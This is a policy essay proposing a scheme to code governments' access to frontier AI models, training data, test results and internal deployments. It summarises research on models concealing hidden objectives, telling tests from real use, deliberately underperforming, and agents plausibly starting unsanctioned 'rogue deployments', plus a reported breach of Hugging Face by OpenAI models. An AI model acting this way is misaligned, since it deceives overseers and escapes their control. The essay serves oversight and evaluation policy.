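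Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, place evaluation techniques on a scale with several levels of grey-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, write about investigations after something has gone wrong. They use "grey-box" to mean access to logs, system prompts and other records of how an organisation deployed the model, but not to the model's internals.

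| Scheme | Result for the Q-4 agreement |
|---|---|
| Bucknall and Trager | basic sampling and supervised fine-tuning; no entry for the rest |
| Charnock and colleagues, by deepest method | grey-box |
| Charnock and colleagues, by access level | below AL1, for lack of checkpoints and a helpful-only model |
| Brundage and colleagues | grey-box because of the traces, plus part of "outside the box" because of the fine-tuning |
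| Tlaie and Farrell | light grey, because of the fine-tuning |
| Dehghantanha and Homayoun | black-box |
| Future of Life Institute survey | API with filters disabled |
| Examples in the EU Code | one of five, or arguably two |
| The scheme proposed here | queries 2, safeguards off 2, traces 2, fine-tuning 1, all others 0 |

Different schemes score the same agreement as black, grey, light grey and below the minimum. Some of this disagreement is only about vocabulary, and the field could settle it by agreeing on definitions. The rest would remain, because ranked levels work only if everyone at one level also has all the access in the levels below, and access isn't granted that way. The Office can retrain Q-4 but cannot query a helpful-only version of it, so the agreement includes some AL2 access without satisfying AL1.

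Suppose a second office gets queries, full output probabilities and a view of some activations, with all classifiers and refusals left in place. Scored by its deepest method, this is also grey-box access. But using one label for both offices would hide the difference a government most needs to know about, which is that the first can find out how much help a determined criminal might get from the model, while the second will mostly measure how often the model refuses.

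Outside-the-box access has no natural place in an ordered scale either. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) ranks it second-lowest of five levels, between behavioural and grey-box access. Brundage and colleagues leave it out of their scale. Charnock and colleagues concede much of this point when they say that the different aspects of access do not seem to substitute for one another, and recommend using their own taxonomy "as a menu". Nine separate codes are clumsier than one level, but they keep those aspects distinct.

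### What deeper access reveals

Seth and Sankarapu report work in which researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate honest answers from strategically deceptive ones in realistic scenarios where the model had something to conceal. The probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on the usual measure for such classifiers, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would score 0.5. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest answers, the probes caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive ones.

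Even with this impressive accuracy, most of the probe's alarms would be false if deception were rare. If one answer in a thousand is deceptive, then 100,000 answers contain 100 deceptive ones. A probe that catches 97 of them will also flag 999 of the 99,900 honest answers, so about one alarm in eleven will be real. The researchers also needed examples that they already knew to be deceptive, and a probe may miss a kind of deception that its examples did not include. An examiner could use such a probe to choose which answers to read closely, but certifying that a model never deceives is much harder.

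In a blind auditing game, one group of researchers gave a model a hidden objective and others tried to find it. According to Seth and Sankarapu, teams with interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal workings, did materially better than a team without access to the data. By their account, the teams differed in both tools and data, so the result supports broader access in general but doesn't show how much of the advantage came from looking inside the model.

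Other researchers used probes on reasoning models and found what they call a refusal cliff. The internal signal for refusing a harmful request drops sharply partway through the model's reasoning, before it begins its answer. An examiner who reads only the output would see a harmful answer and could not tell that the model had come close to refusing. Knowing this is useful to someone trying to repair a safeguard, but less useful to an official who only wants to know whether the model gives harmful answers.

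Not every deep method works well. Sparse autoencoders, a more ambitious technique, try to break a model's activations down into separate concepts. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which the autoencoders did worse than linear probes on practical tasks, and in one study no better than a random baseline. Charnock and colleagues note that the best evidence for using white-box methods to find harmful behaviour and weaknesses comes from open-weight models, because researchers can access their internals. The methods would probably carry over to closed models, though this is an inference from the fact that they are built in much the same way.

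### What behaviour alone cannot settle

In May 2026 Seth and Sankarapu used these findings to make an argument about law. Governments increasingly ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape control and lacks catastrophic capabilities. Most of the evidence they get comes from observing the model's behavior. But a model that hides a property during testing produces the same record as a model that never had it, so officials cannot use that record to distinguish them.

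Testing eliminates models that misbehave openly, but it can't distinguish a model that lacks the hidden property from one that has it and conceals it perfectly. Both would pass with the same probability, so a pass doesn't change the odds between them, however many times the test is run. Concealment is more than a theoretical worry, since Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers told tests apart from real use.

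They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the kind of evidence offered does not support the claim. A fragile claim may well be true. They then compared the access that 21 legal and policy instruments seem to assume with the access that evaluators routinely get, and graded the gap. All seven of the instruments they discuss most fully had a gap. Singapore's testing framework had the smallest. California's SB 53 had the largest, because it calls for assurances about catastrophic risk that require access evaluators do not have. Their grades are rough. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal text, and they acknowledge that deciding what access evaluators should get is partly a value judgement.

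The argument applies only to claims that a model lacks a capability. Seth and Sankarapu agree that behavioural tests are sufficient to show that a capability is present, so if officials want to know whether a model can find software vulnerabilities, querying a helpful-only version may well be enough. The argument also assumes that the model can keep up the concealment, which an examiner who can fine-tune the model has a way to challenge. A model that deliberately underperforms on a task may stop doing so after some training on it. Fine-tuning is still a test of behaviour, but of a model the examiner has changed, which is a good reason to code it separately from plain queries.

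Defenders of behavioural testing reply that aviation and medicine also rely on tests and probabilities, without demanding proof that dangers are absent. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail, and physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of frontier models. This seems right for hidden objectives, but it is weaker for ordinary misuse, where there is already a lot of experience with what attackers try.

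The more serious objection, which the authors themselves call the strongest, is that examining the internals may only move the problem. A probe can give the same result every time and still be measuring something that has nothing to do with safety. They propose asking for three kinds of evidence together:

- a probe that detects the property
- an experiment that disables parts of the model and observes whether the behaviour changes
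- a comparison of the model before and after safety training

If all three agree, coincidence is less likely. If a trial showed that outsiders could not reliably reproduce such evidence, the authors would want governments to ask for more modest assurances.

Even a regime with a 2 in all nine rows would therefore not justify the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. A body that only wants to know about cyberattacks, however, might have adequate access with a 2 for queries and helpful-only models and a 0 for everything else.

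### Depth without a copy of the weights

Developers can fairly reply that almost none of these tests requires handing over the weights. An API can return activations or run a fine-tuning job while the weights stay on the company's servers, and examiners can work on the company's premises, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Tlaie and Farrell call the fullest version of such access "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can indirectly run any process on the model but cannot copy it.

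Brundage and colleagues point to mergers, where companies already let outsiders study sensitive files in "clean rooms" under strict confidentiality. On-site work needs little new technology. Tlaie and Farrell nevertheless called it "currently unfeasible" in 2025, while describing it as the preferred format.

The more technical option is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that keeps what happens inside it hidden even from the machine's owner. The developer can load the model and the examiner can load the tests without either seeing what the other loaded. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this on specialised chips, but only with small systems not in commercial use.

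Seth and Sankarapu would run their proposed trials in enclaves too. They would fix the pass marks in advance, limit computing to about one day on a single high-end chip, and publish a report whatever the result. The pass mark for the probe would be 0.95 on the measure described above. They estimate that enclaves can handle probes and smaller experiments on models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. Experiments that disable components are not yet feasible on models with more than about 405 billion weights, because running such models in current enclaves adds prohibitive overhead.

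So the reply is correct in principle, and more convincing for interfaces than for enclaves. But an interface cannot easily make the examiner independent of the developer. If the developer runs the servers, it may be able to see which tests the examiner runs and prepare the next model for them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that stop the developer from observing or influencing the work. The problem is worse for a government than for a private evaluator, because some of the government's test questions may be classified, and officials may be unwilling to type them into a company's system.

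The codes distinguish full access on the developer's servers from having a copy of the weights. An office that can read and change every activation and run its own programs on the model, but only on the developer's servers, gets a 2 for activations and gradients and a 1 for weights. An office with a copy of the weights in its own building gets a 2 for both. The American agreements allow testing in classified environments, which could mean a copy of the weights on a government machine, a sealed computer supplied by the developer, or a secure connection to the developer's servers. The code for weights is U until someone discloses which arrangement is used.

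## Access to training data, safety tests and internal deployments

An office could have a model's weights and still not know what the developer trained the model on, what the developer's own tests found, or what the developer's employees use the model for. The scheme therefore codes access to information separately from access to the model, on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (comprehensive).

### Four kinds of information, three levels

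Charnock and colleagues divide non-public information about a model into four kinds and describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of disclosure for each. The table gives some of their examples. "Dual-use" material has both legitimate and harmful uses. A system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, and scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks.

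| Kind | 1 (minimal) | 2 (substantial) | 3 (comprehensive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | topics and websites the developer excluded | the share of dual-use material, and how much got past the filters | a full breakdown of the data, with controlled querying |
| Deployment settings | the system prompt, and the model's tools and permissions | non-public tool configurations and sampling settings | the design of the scaffolding |
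| Internal tests | yes-or-no statements about the results | methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | full reports, and transcripts of attempts to attack the model |
| Safety mitigations | a list of safeguards and known vulnerabilities | filter thresholds and error rates | the training data for refusals, and rules on staff access |

Suppose an examiner finds that a model answers virology questions badly. At the minimal level, the developer tells the examiner that it excluded virology papers from the training data, so the model probably lacks the knowledge and is not deliberately underperforming. At the substantial level, the examiner also learns that an estimated 2 percent of those papers got through the filter. At the comprehensive level, the examiner can search the dataset for the few papers that matter most.

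A system prompt can explain a refusal that an examiner would otherwise mistake for inability. Scaffolding design matters because better scaffolding can raise performance without any change to the model. An examiner can learn from a list of mitigations that a classifier exists, and from its error rate how often it misses a dangerous request. The training data for refusals may reveal a kind of request that nobody thought of. OpenAI gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, the minimal level of access to internal tests by attesting that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own.

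The following rule for using these lists is a new proposal. The coder enters the highest level at which the recipient gets at least one item on the list, and goes down one level if the developer chose which examples to show. The rule excludes two items that Charnock and colleagues place at the comprehensive level. It excludes direct access to classifiers, which they list under information about mitigations, because the model access codes already cover it. It also excludes acceptable use policies, which they list under internal tests, because companies often publish them. If a developer publishes its system prompt, the government has minimal access to deployment settings in practice but no right to that access.

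Ranked levels were a problem for model access because an examiner can have a deep kind of access without the shallower ones. They work better for information, because deeper access usually covers what shallower access would reveal. For example, someone who can search a whole dataset can usually work out what share of it is dual-use, while knowing only the share wouldn't let them reconstruct the dataset.

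### What a summary leaves out

Laws and agreements often entitle a government to a summary, which can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose Quillon Labs summarises its biology tests for the Ruritanian Office, reporting that its model Q-4 gave no dangerous help in any of 400 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the Office can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of dangerous help is below about 0.75 percent. Then the Office obtains the transcripts and finds that a classifier blocked 360 of the questions before they reached Q-4. Only 40 attempts tested the model itself, so at the same confidence level the upper limit for its rate is about 7 percent.

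In its February 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic judged the risk of its models automating research and development to be very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this judgement rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members, because the models had become too capable for most of the relevant tests. The survey may well have been the best evidence available, but a government that received only the conclusion would not know how limited that evidence was.

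Transcripts only cover tests the developer decided to run. A right to query a dataset lets officials ask questions the developer did not anticipate. If Quillon states in its summary that it removed papers on a certain family of viruses, the Office can search for the titles, then for translations of the papers, then for forum posts that describe the same methods. The system can return a count of matches without releasing any text. A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the material is absent, since the dataset may contain it in different words.

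*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) separates disclosure by companies from verification by government. A right to summaries covers only disclosure. In the information code, a summary of test results earns a 1, or a 2 if it describes the methods and sample sizes. Raw transcripts of internal tests earn a 3, as do queries of the training dataset. A law that entitles a government only to summaries therefore cannot score above 2, even if it requires them frequently.

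### Results before and after safeguards

Developers can test a model before they add safeguards, after they add them, or both. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that governments need both sets of results. Tests without safeguards estimate how much harm someone could do after getting around them. Tests with safeguards estimate how often they hold. Each combination of results calls for a different response:

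| | Model with safeguards refuses reliably | Model with safeguards often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found without safeguards** | probably safe to release, even with open weights | perhaps safe to release, but the developer should fix the safeguards before its next model |
| **Dangerous capability found without safeguards** | perhaps safe behind an API, if the developer guards the weights | not ready for any release |

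To try this out, the researchers tested four then-current models on questions about dangerous chemistry. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated capability from about 400 multiple-choice questions mild enough for the models to answer. To measure refusals, they turned the questions into open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a screening model classified as unsafe.

| Model | Accuracy on the chemistry questions | Dangerous requests it complied with |
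|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o was about as accurate as o1 but complied with several times as many dangerous requests. Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as often as o1 but knew far less about the subject. An official who saw only the accuracy figures or only the compliance figures would miss one of these differences. The models are obsolete and 39 requests is a small sample, so the percentages no longer matter much, but officials would face the same problem with any current model.

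One objection is that a developer can argue for safety by showing either that the model can't do anything dangerous or that it always refuses, and doesn't need both results. Bowen and colleagues reply that test results also help people plan. Refusal rates on a harmless model show whether the safeguards will be ready for a dangerous one, and capability results show how bad a theft of the weights would be. This reply seems stronger for governments than for companies, because a company is deciding on one release while a government also has to prepare for theft and for the next model.

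The scheme therefore codes internal test results without safeguards separately from results with them. Coders should be wary of loose descriptions. Bowen and colleagues found that Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it refused, and that Meta's models "without guardrails" still refused some requests. If nobody can establish which version a developer tested, both codes are U.

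### Models that stay inside the company

Companies can deploy a model internally for months before releasing it, and Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (*AI Behind Closed Doors*, 2025) expect that some systems may never be released. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and Anthropic did not plan to make it generally available.

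A model used inside the company can be riskier than the same model sold to customers. Employees often use helpful-only versions, and they may let a model read the company's code, launch training runs or direct other models. The model may also help build its successor, so a flaw or hidden objective could carry over into later models.

Customers, researchers, journalists and competitors can all provide evidence about a released model without its developer's cooperation. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that an internal model gets no such outside scrutiny. Regulators therefore depend on what the company chooses to tell them about which models it is running and what those models can do. By contrast, the American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit detailed trial plans before the trials begin.

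Outsiders sometimes first learn of an internal deployment through an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident".

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared the European rules, the California and New York laws, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill that two senators introduced in September 2025. They found three gaps, each of which creates a problem for a coder.

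It is unclear how far these laws cover models used only inside a company. California's and New York's laws both refer to a developer using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. The federal bill would require developers to hand over materials whether or not they release anything, but its main sanction is a ban on deployment, which it defines as providing a model outside the developer's custody. A company that never released a model could therefore ignore the requirement without triggering the ban. Andrš argues that unreleased models may still fall under the EU's AI Act.

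Rules also tend to assume that a model does not change after it is assessed. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be able to do much more, but the company has no duty to report the increase if it judged each change too small to matter. A quarterly report would describe the system as it was on one day.

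The last gap is that regulators need information about a model to establish that the law covers it, but cannot demand that information until they have done so. The federal bill would let officials demand code, training data and weights, the deepest level of access, but only from developers they already know to ask. New York's law helps by requiring large developers to register, though registration identifies only the companies and not the models they run.

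Kwon and Casper suggest triggers based on what a model does, such as performing work that the company relies on or operating with reduced safeguards. Regulators would mostly have to trust the company's account of what a model does. The alternative, a fixed threshold for the total computing power a model uses in operation, would be easier to check, but it would miss some dangerous models and cover some harmless ones.

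### What a report on internal use should contain

In April 2026, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, proposed four categories of disclosure:

| Category | An example of what to ask | Why governments want to know | Why developers hesitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far do internal models surpass public ones, for instance at hacking? | to see the risk and the pace of progress | the answer may reveal an unannounced model |
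| Usage | What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review? | to judge how large an accident could become | competitors could copy the workflow |
| Safety mitigations | Has anyone tried to get the model to fool its monitors? | to know whether the safeguards work | attackers could learn where the weaknesses are |
| Governance | Which uses are forbidden, and who has access? | to assess insider threats and concentrated control | weak procedures look bad |

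The April paper picks out four priority questions, one from each category, for developers who find the full list too burdensome. It proposes that developers report whenever their use of internal models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days.

Delaney and colleagues are more specific about what counts as a change. They want each developer to maintain a safety case, a structured argument that using the model internally is acceptably safe. The argument would cover whether the model, or an employee misusing it, has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. The developer would send an update within 14 days if something undermines the argument, and report quarterly otherwise. They also ask developers to present the best arguments against their own conclusions. This may be optimistic, but it would make a report much more useful to the official judging it.

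There is also pressure in Washington for more disclosure. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, describes a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would have firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Such disclosures fall mainly under the April paper's usage category.

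The April paper concedes that outsiders can't easily verify such reports. A developer could understate a risk, and nobody without access to the model would know. The paper argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false statement leaves a written record. That may be too generous, since the record only hurts the developer if somebody later finds out the truth.

### A scale for internal deployments

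The scheme gives internal deployment its own scale, which is a new proposal.

| Code | What the government gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | nothing |
| 1 | notice that the model exists and is in internal use |
| 2 | periodic risk reports on the model |
| 3 | direct examination of the model in use |
| U | unknown |

Notice has its own level because an office that knows about a model can at least ask about it. The April paper gives low priority to disclosing how many internal deployments are active at once, which is reasonable if the aim is to describe risk. A complete list matters more for measuring access, because without one a government cannot tell whether the reports it receives leave out a model.

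A score of 2 requires a report with some information on each of the four categories in the April paper. A narrower report scores 1. For a 3, government staff must examine the model as employees use it, with the same tools, permissions and monitoring. Testing a copy through an API counts as model access and doesn't qualify for a 3 here, because much of the danger comes from what the company has connected the model to.

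Each code applies only to the models named in the record, because a government's right to access can differ between models. If the federal bill became law, for example, that right would be coded 3 for any internal model officials already knew about, assuming the power to demand materials included observing the model in use, and 0 for other internal models.

Future of Life Institute (2025) used a similar scale to measure how careful companies are. It asked them what safety testing they require before broad internal use, with answers ranging from no formal requirements to the same effort as for a public release. This doesn't measure government access, because a very careful company could still tell the government nothing.

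Direct examination is possible, because a private body has done something close to it. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning traces, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it very hard to shut down. In a separate exercise, which is the clearest precedent for a score of 3, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

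The pilot also shows that voluntary examination is fragile. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, and companies could redact whatever they liked. METR acknowledges that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, and that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its choices. None of this access went to a government, so it does not raise any government's code.

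### A model that is never released

Suppose Quillon builds a research model, Q-5R, to write training code for its other models and does not plan to sell it. An agreement like the one in the earlier example promises the Office each new flagship model ten business days before release. It would not give the Office access to Q-5R, because Q-5R has no release date. If a search confirms that no other rule applies, the Office's right is scored 0.

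If the agreement requires notice within 14 days of a model's first internal use, the Office learns that Q-5R has been running since 3 March, and the code rises to 1. The Office can then ask questions, but it still doesn't know whether Q-5R is dangerous.

With quarterly reports, the code is 2. Between the first report and the second, the share of Q-5R's changes to the training pipeline that human experts review falls from 80 percent to 35 percent. Officials can see that Quillon is relying on the model more and checking it less. But if Quillon gives Q-5R new permissions the day after a report, the Office may not hear about it for almost three months, unless the terms also require an update after a significant change.

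The code is 3 for direct examination. The Office's staff watch Q-5R at work and try to get harmful changes past the reviewers. They find that Quillon counts a change as reviewed if an expert opened it for ten seconds. This would not have appeared in any report, and Quillon's managers may not have known about it.

The scale works for Q-5R because none of its levels refers to release. It doesn't define when internal deployment begins, which is hard to pinpoint when a model moves gradually from experiment to daily use. The coder should copy whatever trigger the terms contain and date the record from it. If the terms let the developer choose the trigger, the coder should note that in the record.

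To score the OpenAI model in the Hugging Face breach, a coder would need to find out whether any government body knew about the model before July, and what that body could examine. The code is U until a source settles this.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Developers have legitimate reasons to resist much of this access. How a company selects and cleans its training data helps set it apart from its rivals. Even the share of computing power it devotes to internal models could reveal its plans, and a sudden rise might push competitors to speed up. Examiners who visit several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Kwon and Casper add that secrets held by governments can be released under transparency laws as well as stolen.

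The usual reply is that banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators already handle secrets like these. Charnock and colleagues list the precautions: reading rooms on the company's premises, accounts that expire, logs of who opened which file, and limits on what examiners can see, based on their task. A developer can also report its computing use as an index instead of raw figures, or tell regulators about a new model some time before it tells the public.

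These precedents show that governments can protect commercial secrets, though building secure facilities and hiring people who understand the material would take time. The objection is also much weaker against some levels of access than others. A list of excluded topics reveals very little. Comprehensive access carries the main risk of exposure, but even then a controlled query can answer an official's question without any data leaving the company. The information code measures what officials can find out, which often doesn't require keeping a copy.

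Sharing test results and safety reports can also expose hazardous details. A transcript of a biology test may describe a particular pathogen, and a report on safeguards may show readers how to get around them. Developers can redact details that the results don't depend on, and limit the most sensitive reports to recipients with strong security. Delaney and colleagues propose putting information about insider threats in a separate confidential annex. They also warn that a misbehaving AI system might read a report about how its developer monitors it. Governments that already handle classified research are probably better equipped than most private evaluators to receive such material.

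Redacting laboratory details from the transcripts does not lower the Office's code if it can still count the attempts and see how each one ended. Transcripts with the outcomes redacted count as no better than a summary. METR's report opens with a statement on whether the companies removed anything important to its conclusions, and a government examiner could publish a similar one.

The objection about reputation is harder to answer. Confidentiality protects a developer from bad publicity but not from a regulator who dislikes the findings. A company that must hand over every bad result also has a reason to run fewer tests. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to explain any kind of evidence they leave out, which would make missing tests visible but would not make developers run them.

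### Breadth in four counts

The codes so far record how much a government learns about each subject. The scheme measures breadth with four separate counts:

- **Kinds of information**, out of six: training data, deployment settings, test results without safeguards, test results with safeguards, safety mitigations and internal deployment. A kind counts if its code is at least 1.
- **Frontier developers**, as a share of a dated list.
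- **Risk domains**, out of six: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons, nuclear and radiological weapons, loss of human control, and mass manipulation.
- **Stages of a model's life**, out of four: training, internal use, the weeks before release and the time after it.

The list of risk domains is a proposal, and another coder might reasonably divide them differently, but the list needs to stay the same from year to year. A programme that concentrates on cyber capabilities, as the classified American one does, covers one of the six domains. The coder counts rights and practice separately and turns any U into a range. For example, if three kinds of information are confirmed and two are unknown, the count is three to five out of six.

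The share of developers covered by access agreements depends heavily on which developers are listed. By May 2026 the American testing centre had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Moon (2026), in *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*, reported in June that the government was asking Meta for its models too. That request does not count as an agreement, so coverage of those six companies was then five out of six, or 83 percent. If the list also includes the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, the same agreements cover five out of nine, or 56 percent. Both figures are defensible, but only if readers can see which developers are on the list.

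Keeping the counts apart matters most when they move in opposite directions. Suppose that in 2026 the Ruritanian Office tests models from three of the six developers on its list for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. In 2027 the government announces an expansion because two more developers have signed. But to get all five to accept the same terms, the Office has agreed to test only for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

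| Count | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of information | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Developers | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Risk domains | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Stages of a model's life | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The press release would mention the five developers. The average of the four counts would not change, because the gain in developers equals the loss in risk domains. The number of developer-domain combinations would fall slightly, from twelve to ten.

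These totals would not help an official decide what to do. The number of developers covered rose from three to five for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but fell from three to zero for chemical weapons and loss of control, so the Office would no longer test whether a model could escape its developer's control.

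## When access begins, how long it lasts and what stays secret

The breadth counts show whether an office examines a model before release, but an examination six weeks before is scored the same as one three days before. The timing code distinguishes the two, as long as coders agree on what "release" means.

### The date to count from

A model can have three launch dates, because the developer's staff usually get access first, then selected partners, then the public. Anthropic planned no public release for Mythos Preview, so a coder counting back from public release would have no starting date.

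Suppose Quillon Labs builds a new model, Q-6. Its staff start using Q-6 on 3 August 2026. The Ruritanian Office gets access on 7 September, a few banks and hospitals on 21 September, and the public on 19 October.

| Event treated as release | When the Office's access began | Timing code |
|---|---|---|
| first internal use, 3 August | 25 business days after | 0 |
| release to partners, 21 September | 10 business days before | 1 |
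| public release, 19 October | 30 business days before | 2 |

Three careful coders could enter three different codes here, and nobody would have misread a date.

For codes 0 to 2, the scheme therefore defines release as the first day anyone outside the developer, other than examiners and the developer's own contractors, can use the model. This definition is a new proposal. An agency that gets the model as a tool counts as a partner, not an examiner. Under this rule Q-6 scores 1, because any flaw the Office found after 21 September would already have been inside somebody's network. The date of first internal use matters only for the top code, 3, which requires access before that date or throughout development.

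The rule's drawback is that it treats a trial with two banks the same as a launch to millions of people. The coder should record all three dates so that anyone who prefers to count from public release can recompute the code.

Summaries of rules often fail to distinguish these dates. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, says the 30-day window in Executive Order 14409 ends when other partners get the model. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* says it ends at "wider release". For a model like Q-6, those two dates are four weeks apart.

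### Twenty business days

The cutoff between codes 1 and 2 comes from the EU's Code of Practice. Charnock and colleagues report that the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. That figure applies to external evaluators rather than the AI Office, and it refers to how long an evaluation lasts, while the timing code measures how early access starts. An office that received a model 40 business days before release but lost access after three would score 2 for timing, even though it had almost no time to work.

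So each record also needs a duration, the number of business days before release on which the office could run tests. Both counts start on the day the first test can run, not the day somebody signs an agreement, and both follow the public holidays of the examiner's country. Holidays can change which code a record gets. METR examined four companies' internal models between 16 February and 16 March 2026, a period with 21 weekdays but only 20 American business days, because 16 February was Presidents' Day.

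According to Charnock and colleagues, one to three weeks is enough for basic prompting, public benchmarks and attacks with existing tools, which together catch the obvious problems. Examiners usually need longer to design a new test, build software that lets the model attempt long tasks, or rerun a test that failed for technical reasons. Low scores from a short evaluation are therefore ambiguous, since the model may be incapable or the examiners may not have had time to get its best performance.

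The duration codes are based on the assumption that staffing stays constant, so that more days mean more expert hours. But offices differ in size, and 25 people with four days have as many person-days as five people with 20. The larger team still can't do everything faster, because some steps depend on the results of others. Coders should note the number of staff if they know it.

Longer evaluations also reduce the number of models an examiner can assess. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. An office that spent 20 business days on each model, one at a time, would assess only about 25 in two years. For the developer, long evaluations tie up staff and can delay a launch.

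### The time evaluators have had

The institute's access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 began on 22 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic released the model five business days later, on 29 September. Charnock and colleagues call this period "less than a week" in one place and one week in another, and they also give one week for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. Either description earns a 1, but similar imprecision could change the score for a period close to 20 days.

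The Future of Life Institute also asked companies for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before a model's release. Three gave an answer in its 2025 survey:

| Company | Longest continuous access | Outside tests finished | Timing code this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | more than 2 weeks, up to 3 | after broad internal deployment | 1 or higher |
| Google DeepMind | more than 3 weeks, up to 5 | no answer | 1 or higher |
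| xAI | more than 5 weeks | before broad internal deployment | 2 or higher |

The last column gives only a minimum because the survey asked how long access lasted, not when it began. An evaluator with three weeks of access may have started three weeks before release or three months before. xAI's answer doesn't establish a score of 3 either, since a few teams may use a model long before its "broad" deployment. As with the survey's answers on depth, none of these figures can be used to fill in a particular government's record.

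METR had four weeks of access in early 2026, much longer than the week with Sonnet 4.5, but METR is a private body. The American testing centre's published total of more than 40 evaluations doesn't include dates, so a coder with only that total enters U for timing in practice.

Delays elsewhere can also shorten an examiner's time. In September 2026, developers held models back from the British institute for 17 days, or 11 to 13 business days depending on where the weekends fell. An institute that expected 20 business days would have had seven to nine left if the developer kept to its launch date.

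### When the tested model is not the released one

Developers keep working on a model until launch. They may train it further, adjust its refusals or replace a classifier, so the model people use may differ from the one examiners tested, a difference called version drift. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change significantly in the 20 business days before release. Earlier access gives examiners more time but makes them less likely to test the final product.

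Companies in the Future of Life Institute's survey handled differences between tested and released versions in different ways. OpenAI provided launch candidates as well as early checkpoints, and xAI reported releasing the same version that went through the last round of safety tests. The British institute and Apollo Research had only snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They shared summaries of their first findings with Anthropic, which tried to reproduce them and compared snapshots with final versions. This is a sensible way to catch changes between versions, but it leaves the developer to check whether an outsider's finding still applies.

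The scheme therefore counts lead time twice, once from the first access to any version and once from the first access to the version the developer released. This double count is also a new proposal. A separate field records whether the two versions are the same, different or U, and the coder notes what changed.

To continue the example, Quillon releases the Office's September snapshot to the banks and hospitals, then trains Q-6 further. On 12 October it gives the Office the launch candidate, which the public gets a week later. The Office therefore had access to some version of Q-6 for 30 business days before public release, but to the public version for only five. Recording only the 30 days would suggest that the Office had six weeks to work on the public version.

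Five days is enough to repeat old tests. Suppose the September snapshot solved 40 of 200 hacking tasks (20 percent) and the launch candidate solves 62 (31 percent). The gap is about two and a half times its standard error. If the two versions were equally capable and the attempts were independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about 1 percent of the time. The Office could conclude that the new training probably made Q-6 better at hacking, but it would have little time left to find out how.

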